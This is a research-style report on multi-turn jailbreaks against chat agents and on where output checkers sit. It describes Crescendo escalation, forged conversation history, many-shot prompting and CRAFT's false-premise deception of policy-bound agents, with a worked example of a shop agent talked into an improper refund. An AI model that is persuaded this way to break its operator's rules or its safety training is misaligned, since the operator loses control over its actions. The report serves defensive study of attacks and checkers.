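# Jailbreaking chat agents through conversation, and checking their outputs in a fresh context

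## Chat agents, their instructions and the checkers around them

A chat agent is a language model that converses with users on behalf of an operator, such as a shop, a bank or the company that built the model. Many agents can also act by calling tools that look up an order, send an email or move money. The operator gives the agent rules, the model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and some users try to get round both. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user sends a series of messages, often harmless individually, until the agent produces something it would have refused if asked outright. To catch such failures, an operator can add a checker, which is a model or program that decides whether the agent's output or action may go through.

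### What the model reads at each turn

A language model keeps no memory between calls. OpenAI, in its developer documentation, describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic, in *Using the Messages API*, tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request unless they use a newer storage option. What feels to the user like one continuing conversation is, for the model, a fresh reading of a transcript that grows by two entries each time. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, write a single turn as

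r_t = M(q_t | H_{t-1})

Here t is the turn number, q_t is the user's message at that turn, M is the model and r_t is its reply. The vertical bar means "given". H_{t-1} is the conversation history before turn t, made up of the message and reply pairs from (q_1, r_1) to (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}). After the model replies, the new pair joins the history, so H_t = H_{t-1} ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}, and the next call uses H_t. At turn 4, the model receives the three earlier user messages, its three replies to them, and the new message. A concession the agent makes at turn 2 is therefore part of the input at every later turn.

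*SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), refines this in two ways. The history starts with H_0, which holds whatever text the operator placed before the conversation, instead of starting empty. The survey also treats the reply as a random draw from a probability distribution. The same message after the same history can therefore bring a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, which gives an attacker a reason to retry.

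Some services now store the conversation so that the developer does not have to send it again, but the earlier turns still count as input. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments that models process) again when a developer continues a stored chain of responses. The only firm limit on how much history the model can read is its context window, the maximum number of tokens in one request.

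The transcript may also contain assistant messages that the model did not write. Anthropic lets developers write the earlier assistant messages themselves, while OpenAI says in its interface reference that messages marked as the assistant's "are presumed to have been generated by the model". An ordinary user of a chat window can only add their own messages, and most of what follows concerns this situation.

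### Instructions, training and refusal

The system prompt is the text that the operator places before the conversation. It contains standing instructions about who the agent works for, what tone to take, which tools to use and when, and what not to reveal. The user usually doesn't see it.

Model developers publish rules for what happens when the user wants something that the system prompt forbids. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that gives every instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Hard rules rank highest, and neither operators nor users can override them. Most of these rules prohibit contributing to catastrophic or physical harm, breaking the law or undermining the chain of command. The operator's instructions rank next, then the user's, along with a large set of defaults that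 either party may change. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 but kept this ranking. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developer.

Developers train a model to follow these rules by steering it toward responses that people or other models have rated as better. They also attack the model deliberately, a practice known as red-teaming, and add the failures to the training data. A trained model usually refuses plainly harmful requests, but training does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Its reasons include that no training process can cover every context that arises in real use, and that a model may give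 the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

A further weakness is that the system prompt, the user's messages, the results of tool calls and the agent's own replies all reach the model as one continuous stream of tokens. Short tags mark which stretch came from whom, and the model has learned to give some tags more weight than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models keep track of those tags. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so that the classes differed only in their tags. Then they applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the probes gave the model's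 own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With all tags removed, the figure was 83%. It was 85% again when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in the tag for user text, so the style of the reasoning had outweighed its tag.

That was a case study of a single conversation, though Ye and colleagues found similar results in other models. These results bear on persuasion because an operator's rule and a customer's argument against it are both text in the same input, and nothing except the model's learned habits ensures that it follows the rule.

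### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and two kinds of rule

In a jailbreak, the user gets the agent to break its instructions or safety rules. In a prompt injection, a third party hides hostile text in a web page, an email or a document that the agent will read through a tool, so the user may be the victim. Ye and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, for both cases, whenever the hostile text imitates a source with more authority, and they distinguish "chat jailbreaks" from "agent hijacking". This report uses the narrower meaning because the two attacks leave a checker with different evidence. In a prompt injection, the user's own request is trustworthy, so a checker can test whether the agent's action serves it. The same test is unreliable in a jailbreak because the user's messages are the attack.

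Which rule the agent breaks also matters. In an invented example, an online shop that sells coffee machines runs a chat agent with a refund tool. The system prompt allows the agent to refund orders within 30 days of delivery and requires it to pass later requests to staff. A customer whose machine arrived 74 days ago asks for a refund, and the agent correctly declines. Over the next few messages, the customer gets the agent to agree that the machine was probably faulty from the start and that a fair shop would make an exception. The customer then asks it to go ahead, and the agent refunds $400.

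A filter for dangerous content would not flag anything in this exchange, and the same refund would have been good service on day 12. A general safety rule, such as the one against helping to build a weapon, applies to every operator, so the developer can train it into the model once. The 30-day limit is one shop's rule, which the shop may change next month, and the model gets it only from the system prompt. Checking whether the agent broke the limit requires both the rule and the delivery date.

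Most published measurements concern safety rules. Zhang and colleagues use 159 requests from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, and the experiments in the survey by Li and colleagues draw on similar collections. These results show how far a conversation can move a model away from what its developer trained it to do, but they apply to the shop only by analogy. It may well be easier to persuade a model to drop a business rule, since it hasn't been specifically trained to defend it, but neither set of experiments tests that.

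### Where a checker sits and what it can read

A checker placed before the reply screens the user's message and can stop a bad request before the agent spends any computation on it, but it has to predict what the agent would have answered. A checker placed after the reply judges the text the agent actually wrote, but the user waits longer to see it. A checker can also be placed before an action, where it holds a tool call until it approves the call. This last position matters most for the shop, because the refund call is what costs it $400, not the apologetic message to the customer.

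Commercial systems combine several such layers. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the parts of its products that lie outside the model. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results for proprietary models may reflect safeguards such as the safety classifiers around GPT-5 and the prompt filtering for Gemini 3 Pro, as well as the model's own behaviour. When an attack on a commercial service fails, an outsider often cannot tell which layer stopped it.

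Where a checker is placed and what it reads are separate choices. For example, two checkers may both sit in front of the refund tool, while one reads a single line and the other reads an hour of conversation. Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of observation: the current turn, the full session, and several linked sessions. This report needs to divide their turn-level scope further, to separate checkers that see only the agent's output from those that also see the message that prompted it.

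| What the checker reads | Scope in Li and colleagues | What it has to go on in the shop case |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone, with the rules | Turn | A $400 refund on an order, to compare with the 30-day limit if the delivery date is also supplied |
| The exchange: the output and the input that produced it | Turn | The refund, and a last message asking the agent to go ahead |
| The whole conversation | Session | The early refusal and each step by which the customer undid it |
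| Several conversations | Cross-session | The same customer trying the same approach in other chats |

A fresh-context check examines the output in a new context, without the conversation. An exchange check does the same but also reads the input that triggered the output. Two other kinds of check read the full conversation. In an in-conversation check, the model that decides has the conversation in its own context. This model is often the agent itself, checking whether its next step is allowed. In a whole-conversation check, a separate checker receives the full history and inspects it for an attack spread over several turns. Unlike the separate checker, an agent that checks itself has taken part in the conversation and already agreed to parts of it.

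### How researchers keep score

Experiments on jailbreaks usually include a judge, a model that reads outputs and decides, for the researchers' records, whether an attack worked. The judge is easy to confuse with the checker. Li and colleagues separate it from the deployed monitor in their formal model, and the notation of Zhang and colleagues shows why this is sensible. They write the judge's verdict as E(r_t, x) or E(H_t, x), where x is the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants. The judge is given x in advance, whereas a deployed checker has to infer from whatever it reads whether anyone is seeking harmful behaviour at all. A judge's high accuracy therefore does not show that the same model would do well as a checker. In many automated attacks, the attacker's software also uses each of the judge's verdicts to choose the next message.

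The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden goals for which the attack obtains an output that the judge accepts as meeting the goal. The attack can succeed at any point within its budget of turns and retries, so a rate of 60% may include goals reached only after many failed conversations.

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the judge and the budget are the same, and Zhang and colleagues found that both matter a great deal. Foot-In-The-Door, an attack that works up to its goal through small requests, succeeded against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 138 of 159 goals (86.8%) according to its own judge. When three different judges all had to agree, the same outputs counted as successes on only 28 goals (17.6%). The better-known Crescendo attack fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%. Changing the budget had effects of similar size for some methods. ActorBreaker,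 which approaches its goal from several different angles, fell from 64.8% to 30.8% on the same model when the researchers cut its budget from up to 50 interactions to 10 and no longer let it start over.

Evaluating a defence also requires measuring its false positives, the harmless outputs that the checker flags, as well as the attack success rate. A checker that blocked every refund would reduce the success rate of refund attacks to zero but make the agent useless. Because attacks are rare in ordinary use, even a low false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, 20 of them attempts at an improper refund, and the checker makes one decision in each. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, it stops about 100 honest customers a day. Even if it also catches all 20 attackers, about five out of six flags fall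 on honest customers.

Context affects both kinds of error. The customer's earlier messages might show that an odd-looking refund is proper, or that a routine-looking one follows a long effort to manipulate the agent. But in a jailbreak, the customer writes those messages to persuade a language model, and the checker is often a language model too, so the messages could also persuade the checker. The operator therefore has to decide what the checker should be allowed to read.

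## How a conversation is used to move an agent past its instructions

Attackers arrange their conversations in different ways, and what a checker needs to read depends on where the attack becomes visible. Li and colleagues sort the 45 methods in their survey by what the attacker organizes: the messages, the plan behind them, several versions of one conversation, or several separate conversations. A method can have more than one label. Two reviewers independently agreed on the labels of 40 methods and settled the other five by discussion. The counts below are totals of the labels in the survey's list.

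| Type of attack | What the attacker organizes | Methods with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content and order of the messages, so that earlier turns make the last request look normal | 40 |
| Strategy refinement | The plan, which may follow a schedule or change after each reply | 32 |
| Trajectory branching | Several related conversations toward one goal, which share what worked | 8 |
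| Session splitting | Parts of the goal, each in an isolated conversation | 3 |

Li and colleagues also recorded the minimum someone would have to read to recognize each attack. This is the full conversation for 28 methods, several linked conversations or branches for 11, and a single turn for only 6. These are judgements about how the attacks work, not results from running a detector on them.

### Gradual escalation

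*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that later papers often use for comparison. The attacker opens with a harmless general question related to the goal. In each later message, the attacker picks out something in the agent's last reply and asks for a little more of it, or for the same thing in another form. The attacker steers but adds little content, so the agent writes nearly all of the objectionable text. In the coffee-machine shop, the customer might ask what usually goes wrong with this model, then which of those faults would explain the noise their machine makes, then what a fair shop does about a fault like that. The agent's final reply might alarm a reader, even though none of the customer's messages would.

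The researchers tested how much each step matters on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose a mild goal, a paragraph containing a swear word. They first asked about swearing in general, then asked about one word, and finally asked the model to use "it". They measured the probability that the reply would open with agreement. With all three messages, the probability was 99.9%. Without the first, it fell to 17.3%. When the third message named its target instead of referring back to the earlier text, the probability fell below 1%, even with the first two messages unchanged. This is a single example on an old model, but the differences are very large.

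In manual tests of ten tasks on each of seven chat systems, Crescendo succeeded in 69 of 70 cases, with at most four attempts per task. The systems included ChatGPT with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3. In two of the successes, Google's Gemini Pro wrote the forbidden text, but a separate filter on its output then caught it.

Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the messages over at most ten rounds. On 50 harmful requests, the automated conversations succeeded 56.2% of the time with GPT-4 and 82.6% with Gemini Pro. The best rival methods reached 40.0% and 42.4%, respectively. With ten tries at each request, the automated attack succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 requests with GPT-4 and on all 50 with Gemini Pro.

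Part of this success comes from backtracking. When the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused message and the refusal from the target's history, then tries another wording, up to ten times. Some chat products let a person do the same by editing an earlier message. The agent then continues from a history that doesn't include the refusal, and a checker given the same history wouldn't see the refusal either.

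Defences that hold against single messages can fail against an attack spread over a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested circuit breakers, a form of training meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it heads toward harmful output. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, whereas earlier work had found that various single-turn attacks succeeded against circuit breakers 3.8% of the time on average. The 54.2% figure comes from a model acting as judge, which did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they also carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

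*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2025) describes Echo Chamber, a later attack that relies even more on the agent's own words. The attacker plants innocuous-looking fragments that hint at the subject and the kind of document wanted, then asks for several continuations. The attacker picks the passage closest to the goal and keeps asking the model to expand on what it has written. A careful reader might find the opening fragments odd, but couldn't understand a later request to elaborate on the second paragraph without seeing that paragraph.

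On 12 harmful tasks and seven models from OpenAI and Google, Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo and 9.5% for a well-known single-message jailbreak. Crescendo did better than Echo Chamber on fraud and manipulation tasks, with 66.7% against 50.0%. The ranking is tentative because each category had only three tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the attack messages and judged the results. Crescendo's lower score here also doesn't show that models had become safer since 2024, because the models, tasks, judge and number of tries all differed.

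### Framing the request and splitting the goal

Li and colleagues count two further patterns as dialogue escalation, although the requests in them need not grow steadily more extreme. In the first, the attacker uses the early turns to set up a role, purpose or story that makes the last request look legitimate, and the agent accepts it and adds detail. Some methods use analogy. The agent answers a harmless question, and the attacker then has it apply the structure of that answer to a harmful one. Alobaid and colleagues describe another method, Red Queen, which presents the harmful goal as an attempt to prevent harm.

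When an attacker uses a frame, the last message would often alarm someone who read it alone, because the request is fairly direct and the excuse for it is in the earlier turns. Suppose the shop's customer spends several messages claiming to be testing the refund system for the shop's quality team, then asks for a refund on their own order. Without that story, the last message is a request to refund a machine delivered 74 days ago.

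In the second pattern, the attacker splits the goal into questions that each have an ordinary answer. If the attacker then asks the agent to combine the answers, that request or the reply may reveal the attack. But the attacker can combine them elsewhere, and then no message or reply has to look harmful. The three session-splitting methods go further by collecting the answers in separate conversations.

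Splitting works better for information than for actions, since a refund has to happen through a tool call at some point. But some actions can be split too. If the shop's agent needed staff approval for any refund above $150, a customer could ask for three smaller refunds on the same order, each for a different reason and within the limit, that add up to more than $150.

### Attackers that revise their plan

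If an attacker writes every message in advance, the attack cannot recover when the agent refuses. Zhang and colleagues break an automated attack into parts that run in a loop. At each turn, a generator writes the next message from the goal, the strategy, the conversation so far and earlier scores. The target replies, and an evaluator scores the reply. A controller then decides whether to move on, reword the message, return to an earlier turn or stop. Of the five attacks they compared, Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message in response to the conversation, while the other three plan the sequence first and make only local repairs.

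When Zhang and colleagues held the budget and the judge fixed, most of the difference in success between attacks came from how they generated their messages. Rewording and control of the loop gave moderate gains. An attack that combined the best parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming beat both on 19 of 21 target models.

In their survey, Li and colleagues group strategy-refinement attacks by how much the attacker decides during the conversation. The simplest attacks follow a fixed schedule of increasingly direct requests. Others use an optimization algorithm that picks the next move from a numerical score. In the most flexible attacks, a language model analyzes why the agent refused and rewrites the plan, so each refusal helps the attacker learn what to avoid. This approach succeeded most often in the survey's controlled comparison. If the attacker has backtracked, the final transcript may be missing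 the failed attempts, which are the messages most likely to alarm a reader.

Trajectory branching makes the failures even harder to see. The attacker continues a conversation in several directions at once, drops the branches where the agent refuses, and develops the ones where it partly complies. Someone who reads only the successful branch sees a fairly smooth conversation and none of the abandoned branches.

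People can adapt in this way too. *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on automated multi-turn testing, cites earlier work in which human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time over several turns, against defences that automated single-turn attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time.

Recent models resist automated attackers much better, though not completely. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. An attack that searches through a tree of rewritten prompts succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Fable 5 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play succeeded in less than 0.2% of attempts on the two models that faced them, so the attacker's use of feedback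 made a large difference. However, the tree search refines a single prompt and doesn't build up a dialogue, so these rates are weak evidence of how the same models would respond to Crescendo or Echo Chamber.

Resistance also varies by developer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits Franco's results, in which some individual requests got through to Fable 5 but no single technique worked reliably.

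### Forged history

An attacker who can write the agent's side of the conversation doesn't need to persuade it. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes one version of this, called the context compliance attack. The attacker inserts a made-up reply in which the agent seems to discuss a forbidden subject and offer to say more, and then accepts the offer. The agent writes only the final answer, because the attacker supplies the whole history. A reader who saw only the attacker's last message would find it harmless, since the alarming text is in the forged reply.

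Russinovich and Salem tried this on 11 tasks, with up to five attempts each, and checked the outputs by hand. The method worked on nearly all the models, usually on the first attempt. Only the two Llama 2 models refused every task.

In *CHASE*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the invented reply with a real conversation from a weaker model. For each harmful request, they prepared six scripts of four messages and ran them on Qwen1.5-72B, an open model they had found easy to jailbreak. They then moved the successful conversations into the target's history, as if the target had written the replies, and added a fixed message asking for more detail. The weaker model supplied most of the harmful content.

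On a collection of 520 harmful requests, GPT-4o answered none when asked directly and 95.2% after the transfer. Success required agreement between two automated judges and at least three of five human reviewers. When Hao and colleagues instead used histories from another jailbreak whose outputs were more obviously harmful, the success rate on GPT-4o fell to 21.9%. A forged history therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, because the target can still recognize the conversation as harmful.

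They also tested defences. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model that received the transferred history as context, reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o only to 78.1%. A reminder before each user message to refuse harmful requests, even if they came indirectly through the history, reduced it to 12.3%. Hao and colleagues argue that such defences make models less useful, but the reminder had only a small effect in their tests. On a set of harmless and harmful prompts, GPT-4o's rate of appropriate responses fell from 98.2% to 97.1% with the reminder and to 82.0% with Llama Guard. The reminder might work less well against an attacker who knew about it, since CHASE always uses the same closing message.

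Forged replies are possible because many services rebuild the conversation from whatever the client sends. Suppose the shop's web page keeps the transcript in the customer's browser and sends all of it with each new message. A customer with some technical skill could change the agent's earlier refusal into a promise of a refund. If the shop's server keeps the transcript instead, the browser sends only the new message and the server adds it to its own copy, so the customer has no way to submit a message as the agent's.

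According to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, Copilot and ChatGPT avoid the context compliance attack because they keep the conversation on the server. A service that doesn't store every conversation can instead sign the history with a secret key and reject any altered copy. Neither measure protects an open model on the attacker's own computer, because the attacker controls the entire input.

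Keeping the history on the server also doesn't stop a user from typing an imitation dialogue inside an ordinary message. Hao and colleagues describe an earlier attack that did this with guessed markers for who was speaking, and Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed another jailbreak based on injected dialogue. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can outweigh its tag, which suggests why such imitations might work. Server-held history does nothing against Crescendo, because the agent wrote every reply itself.

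### Agents with business rules

The experiments so far concern harmful content. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested a setting closer to the shop, where customer-service agents have tools and a written policy, and customers want an exception. They adapted an existing set of simulated airline and retail tasks, keeping 20 airline requests that broke the policy and creating 30 retail cases in which the agent had to verify the customer's identity before acting. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, such as cancelling a ticket that did not qualify for cancellation.

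The attacker, CRAFT, has four language-model components. One finds the parts of the policy that stand in the way. Another plans a false premise, such as that the customer bought insurance or that the airline cancelled the flight. A third lists true facts that the customer should avoid mentioning, and the fourth conducts the conversation, for up to 30 turns. The false premise would make the request proper if it were true, and the agent acts on it without checking. Often no message would alarm a reader, because an honest customer with insurance might write the same thing, and only the booking record shows that the claim is false.

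The researchers ran four conversations for each task and calculated the chance of success over several tries. If c of n conversations succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of the four conversations succeeded, pass@1 is 50% and pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. The table gives the airline results with GPT-4o as both attacker and agent.

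| Customer's approach | One try | Four tries |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Direct attempt to override the instructions | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Repeated insistence | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Plain request, no tactics | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Stock jailbreak prompt | 35.0% | 50.0% |

The agent failed 42.5% of the time when customers used no tactics, so much of the failure was ordinary unreliability in following the policy. Planned deception raised the failure rate by 27.5 percentage points, while the stock jailbreak worked less often than simply asking.

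In the retail tasks, the same attacker succeeded in only 2.5% of conversations with GPT-4o and 31.7% with Qwen2.5 70B, the weakest of the five agents tested. The retail rule required one fixed step before any sensitive action, while the airline policy had many conditions that depended on the facts of the booking. This may explain the lower success rates in retail, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

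CRAFT's success in the airline tasks depended most on analysing the policy and planning the deception. Its success rate fell from 70.0% to 55.0% without the component that analysed the policy, and to 46.6% without the one that planned the false premise. Nakash and colleagues also stress leaving out damaging facts, but removing the component that did this lowered the rate only to 67.5%. Persistence also helped, because an agent that had rejected a false premise often accepted it when the attacker raised it again later in a subtler form.

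These results come from small simulations with 2024 models, and CRAFT had the full text of the policy, which a real customer may not have. They still show that conversation can defeat a business rule as well as a safety rule, but the deception often works differently than in Crescendo. A customer who falsely claims to have insurance misleads the agent about the facts without changing its view of the policy. A checker with the booking record could catch that lie without reading the conversation, but without the record it could miss the lie even if it read the full transcript.

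Nakash and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through the agent's instructions. Telling the agent that the policy outranked the user's requests did little. Repeating the policy before every reply worked better, especially when the reminder contained only the rules relevant to the request. But even against this best defence, CRAFT succeeded within four tries more than 80% of the time, on average across the five agents.

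## Why earlier turns change what the model says next

Multi-turn jailbreaks work because a model can reply differently to the same message depending on the conversation before it. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for this, and all may be partly right because they describe the model at different levels. In some experiments, researchers changed one thing, such as the number of examples in the prompt, and the replies changed. In other studies, they only observed that an internal measurement differed between successful and failed attacks, and that difference may be a cause of success or a side effect.

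| Proposed cause | Best evidence | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies | Intervention: researchers edited or hid those replies, with mixed results | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3 and 3.1 |
| The model learns from examples in the conversation | Intervention: researchers varied the number of examples | Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and other models from 2023; Llama 3.1 8B |
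| Attention spreads away from the harmful request and the system prompt | Correlation | Llama 2 7B, for the harmful request |
| The model's internal representation of harmful text moves toward that of harmless text | Intervention for the effect of history on the representation, correlation for its link to compliance | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| The model drifts from its trained assistant character | Intervention on the model's activations | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B |

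None of these is a current frontier model. Research on internal causes relies on open models because it requires access to their activations.

### Continuing its own replies

A language model first learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. Later training teaches it to predict what one character, a helpful assistant, would say. If the assistant in a transcript has already answered three questions on a subject, a fourth answer is a more natural continuation than a sudden refusal, so earlier compliance would make further compliance more likely.

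Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, tested this by editing the conversation history. Their software removed safety warnings from the target model's replies before adding them, and dropped exchanges in which the target kept refusing. They compared attacks with and without this editing on 50 harmful requests. When the attacker followed a fixed plan, editing raised the success rate on five of six models, for example from 34% to 48% on Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 70% to 68% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the attacker also revised the plan as it went, editing raised the rate on all six, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Most of these gains are small, since one request accounts for 2 points.

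The attack can work even if the model didn't write the earlier replies itself. The CHASE attack by Hao and colleagues worked with replies from a weaker model. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, researchers pasted a whole Crescendo conversation into one user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the assistant's. The attack generally still worked, and the model's activations were nearly the same. When the researchers instead prevented the model from using its earlier replies, the activations changed clearly in some conversations and very little in others, where the user's messages probably had more influence.

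Earlier compliance isn't always enough, either. In the swear-word test by Russinovich and colleagues, the same two opening messages did little unless the last message referred back to the earlier text. So the model seems to continue whatever text is in its context, including its own. A separate question, which matters for checkers, is whether it also judges its own output more leniently.

### Learning from examples in the conversation

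Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. Given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word. Researchers call this in-context learning. An attacker can use it by supplying examples of an assistant answering harmful questions.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues tried this with very long prompts in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). They used a model without safety training to write hundreds of exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They put the shots in random order and added a new harmful request at the end. Five shots had no effect on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, but 256 worked consistently. On yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 shots were enough for all five models tested, which came from four developers.

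The effect grew according to a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples, and E is the average over many requests. The left side is large when the reply is very unlikely and falls to zero as the reply becomes certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the value falls, and K is the floor it approaches.

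Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The typical probability of the harmful reply is then about 0.005% after one example, 0.7% after four, 8% after 16, 29% after 64 and 54% after 256. A tester who counted harmful replies to prompts with only a few examples might conclude that the model was safe, although the law predicts that longer prompts would often produce them. This is why Anil and colleagues measured probabilities instead of only counting harmful replies.

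The law also helps in judging defences. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training and training on examples of the attack itself both raised C but did not lower α. In the invented case, doubling C to 20 means the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. That may be enough protection for a model that accepts only short prompts. With a long context window, the attacker can add more examples, so lasting protection requires a lower α or a higher K.

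Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the curve. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper reply. Before this training, 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user made the model insult its user too in nearly every case. Afterwards, at least 97% of its replies were appropriate. They credit the difference from the earlier result to training examples in which the attacker imitated the user and assistant tags. But the model was small and can't read very long prompts, so the curve might start to fall again with hundreds of examples.

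Many-shot attacks seem to rely on ordinary in-context learning. Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples. Similar curves don't prove a shared mechanism, though. Ackerman and Panickssery's model could still learn a harmless task from examples after it had stopped copying harmful ones.

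Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as evidence about which character the model should play. They assume two options, the model's usual character and a target character, and use "belief" to mean the probability on the target, which they estimate from the model's answers. The formula is

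log odds of the target character = b + γ · N^(1−δ) + a · m

where N is the number of examples. The starting value b is usually strongly negative because training has made the target character unlikely. γ is the weight of the evidence, and δ (which the paper writes as α) makes each new example count for less than the one before. The last term covers steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the model's activations with strength m, and a is the model's sensitivity to it.

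Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Suppose b is −6, γ is 1, δ is 0.5 and there is no steering. The target character's probability is then 0.2% with no examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64. The evidence builds up steadily, but the behaviour appears to change suddenly around the tipping point of 36. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the tipping point moves to 16.

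Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with yes/no questions about five undesirable characters, such as a narcissist. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and the predicted and actual tipping points at 0.97. These results strongly support the formula in that setting, since the researchers varied both the examples and the activations.

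A real conversation is much messier, and the early replies in a Crescendo attack are not examples of harmful behaviour. If examples work as evidence, a refusal in the history is evidence for the model's usual character, which would explain why attackers gain by deleting refusals. Anil and colleagues also found that examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 answer requests about deception, but examples from every other category did. A few concessions on one narrow subject may therefore not lead to concessions on others. The power law can't predict how many turns a persuasive customer needs, because no one has measured how much evidence an argument or concession provides compared with a full example.

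### Attention to the request and the system prompt

Attention is the step in which a language model draws on earlier tokens to compute the next one. The model does this in many parallel units called heads. Each head assigns weights to the tokens available to it, and these weights add up to one, so the average token gets a smaller weight in a longer conversation.

In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting* (2025), Du, Mo and colleagues compared these weights in successful and failed attacks. They ran 100 five-turn dialogues on Llama 2 7B, each moving from a harmless question to a harmful one, and found by hand that 22 had succeeded. They averaged the weights over all layers and heads while the model wrote its last reply. The final request received significantly less attention in the successful attacks. User messages in the middle of the dialogue received almost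 none, and the model's earlier replies received more.

In one example, the request was framed as the plot of a novel about a robbery. When the researchers sent it alone, the word "heist" received 7% of the attention and the model refused. When they sent it after four other turns, the word received 3% and the model complied. Du and colleagues suggest that the model refuses only if the attention on harmful words crosses some threshold.

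The comparison can't show that less attention to the request caused the compliance. Any long history dilutes attention, manipulative or not. The researchers also measured attention while the model was writing its answer. A refusal may draw more on the request than a compliant answer does, so the difference in attention could be a result of refusing. Du and colleagues then built an attack that searches for histories with low attention to the final request. It succeeded on 57.7% of 520 requests with Llama 2, compared with 30.4% for the best of three rival attacks. But the attack also inserts invented harmful exchanges and stock jailbreak framings, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

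The system prompt could lose influence in the same way. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this by Li and others, a different team from the one that wrote the survey of attacks. Li's team gave models a character in the system prompt and found that they kept to it noticeably less well within a few turns. The team attributed this gradual loss, often called instruction drift, to "attention decay", meaning that the model gives less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Instruction drift could affect the coffee-machine shop even without an attacker, because the system prompt states the 30-day limit once, at the start, and every new message moves it further from the reply.

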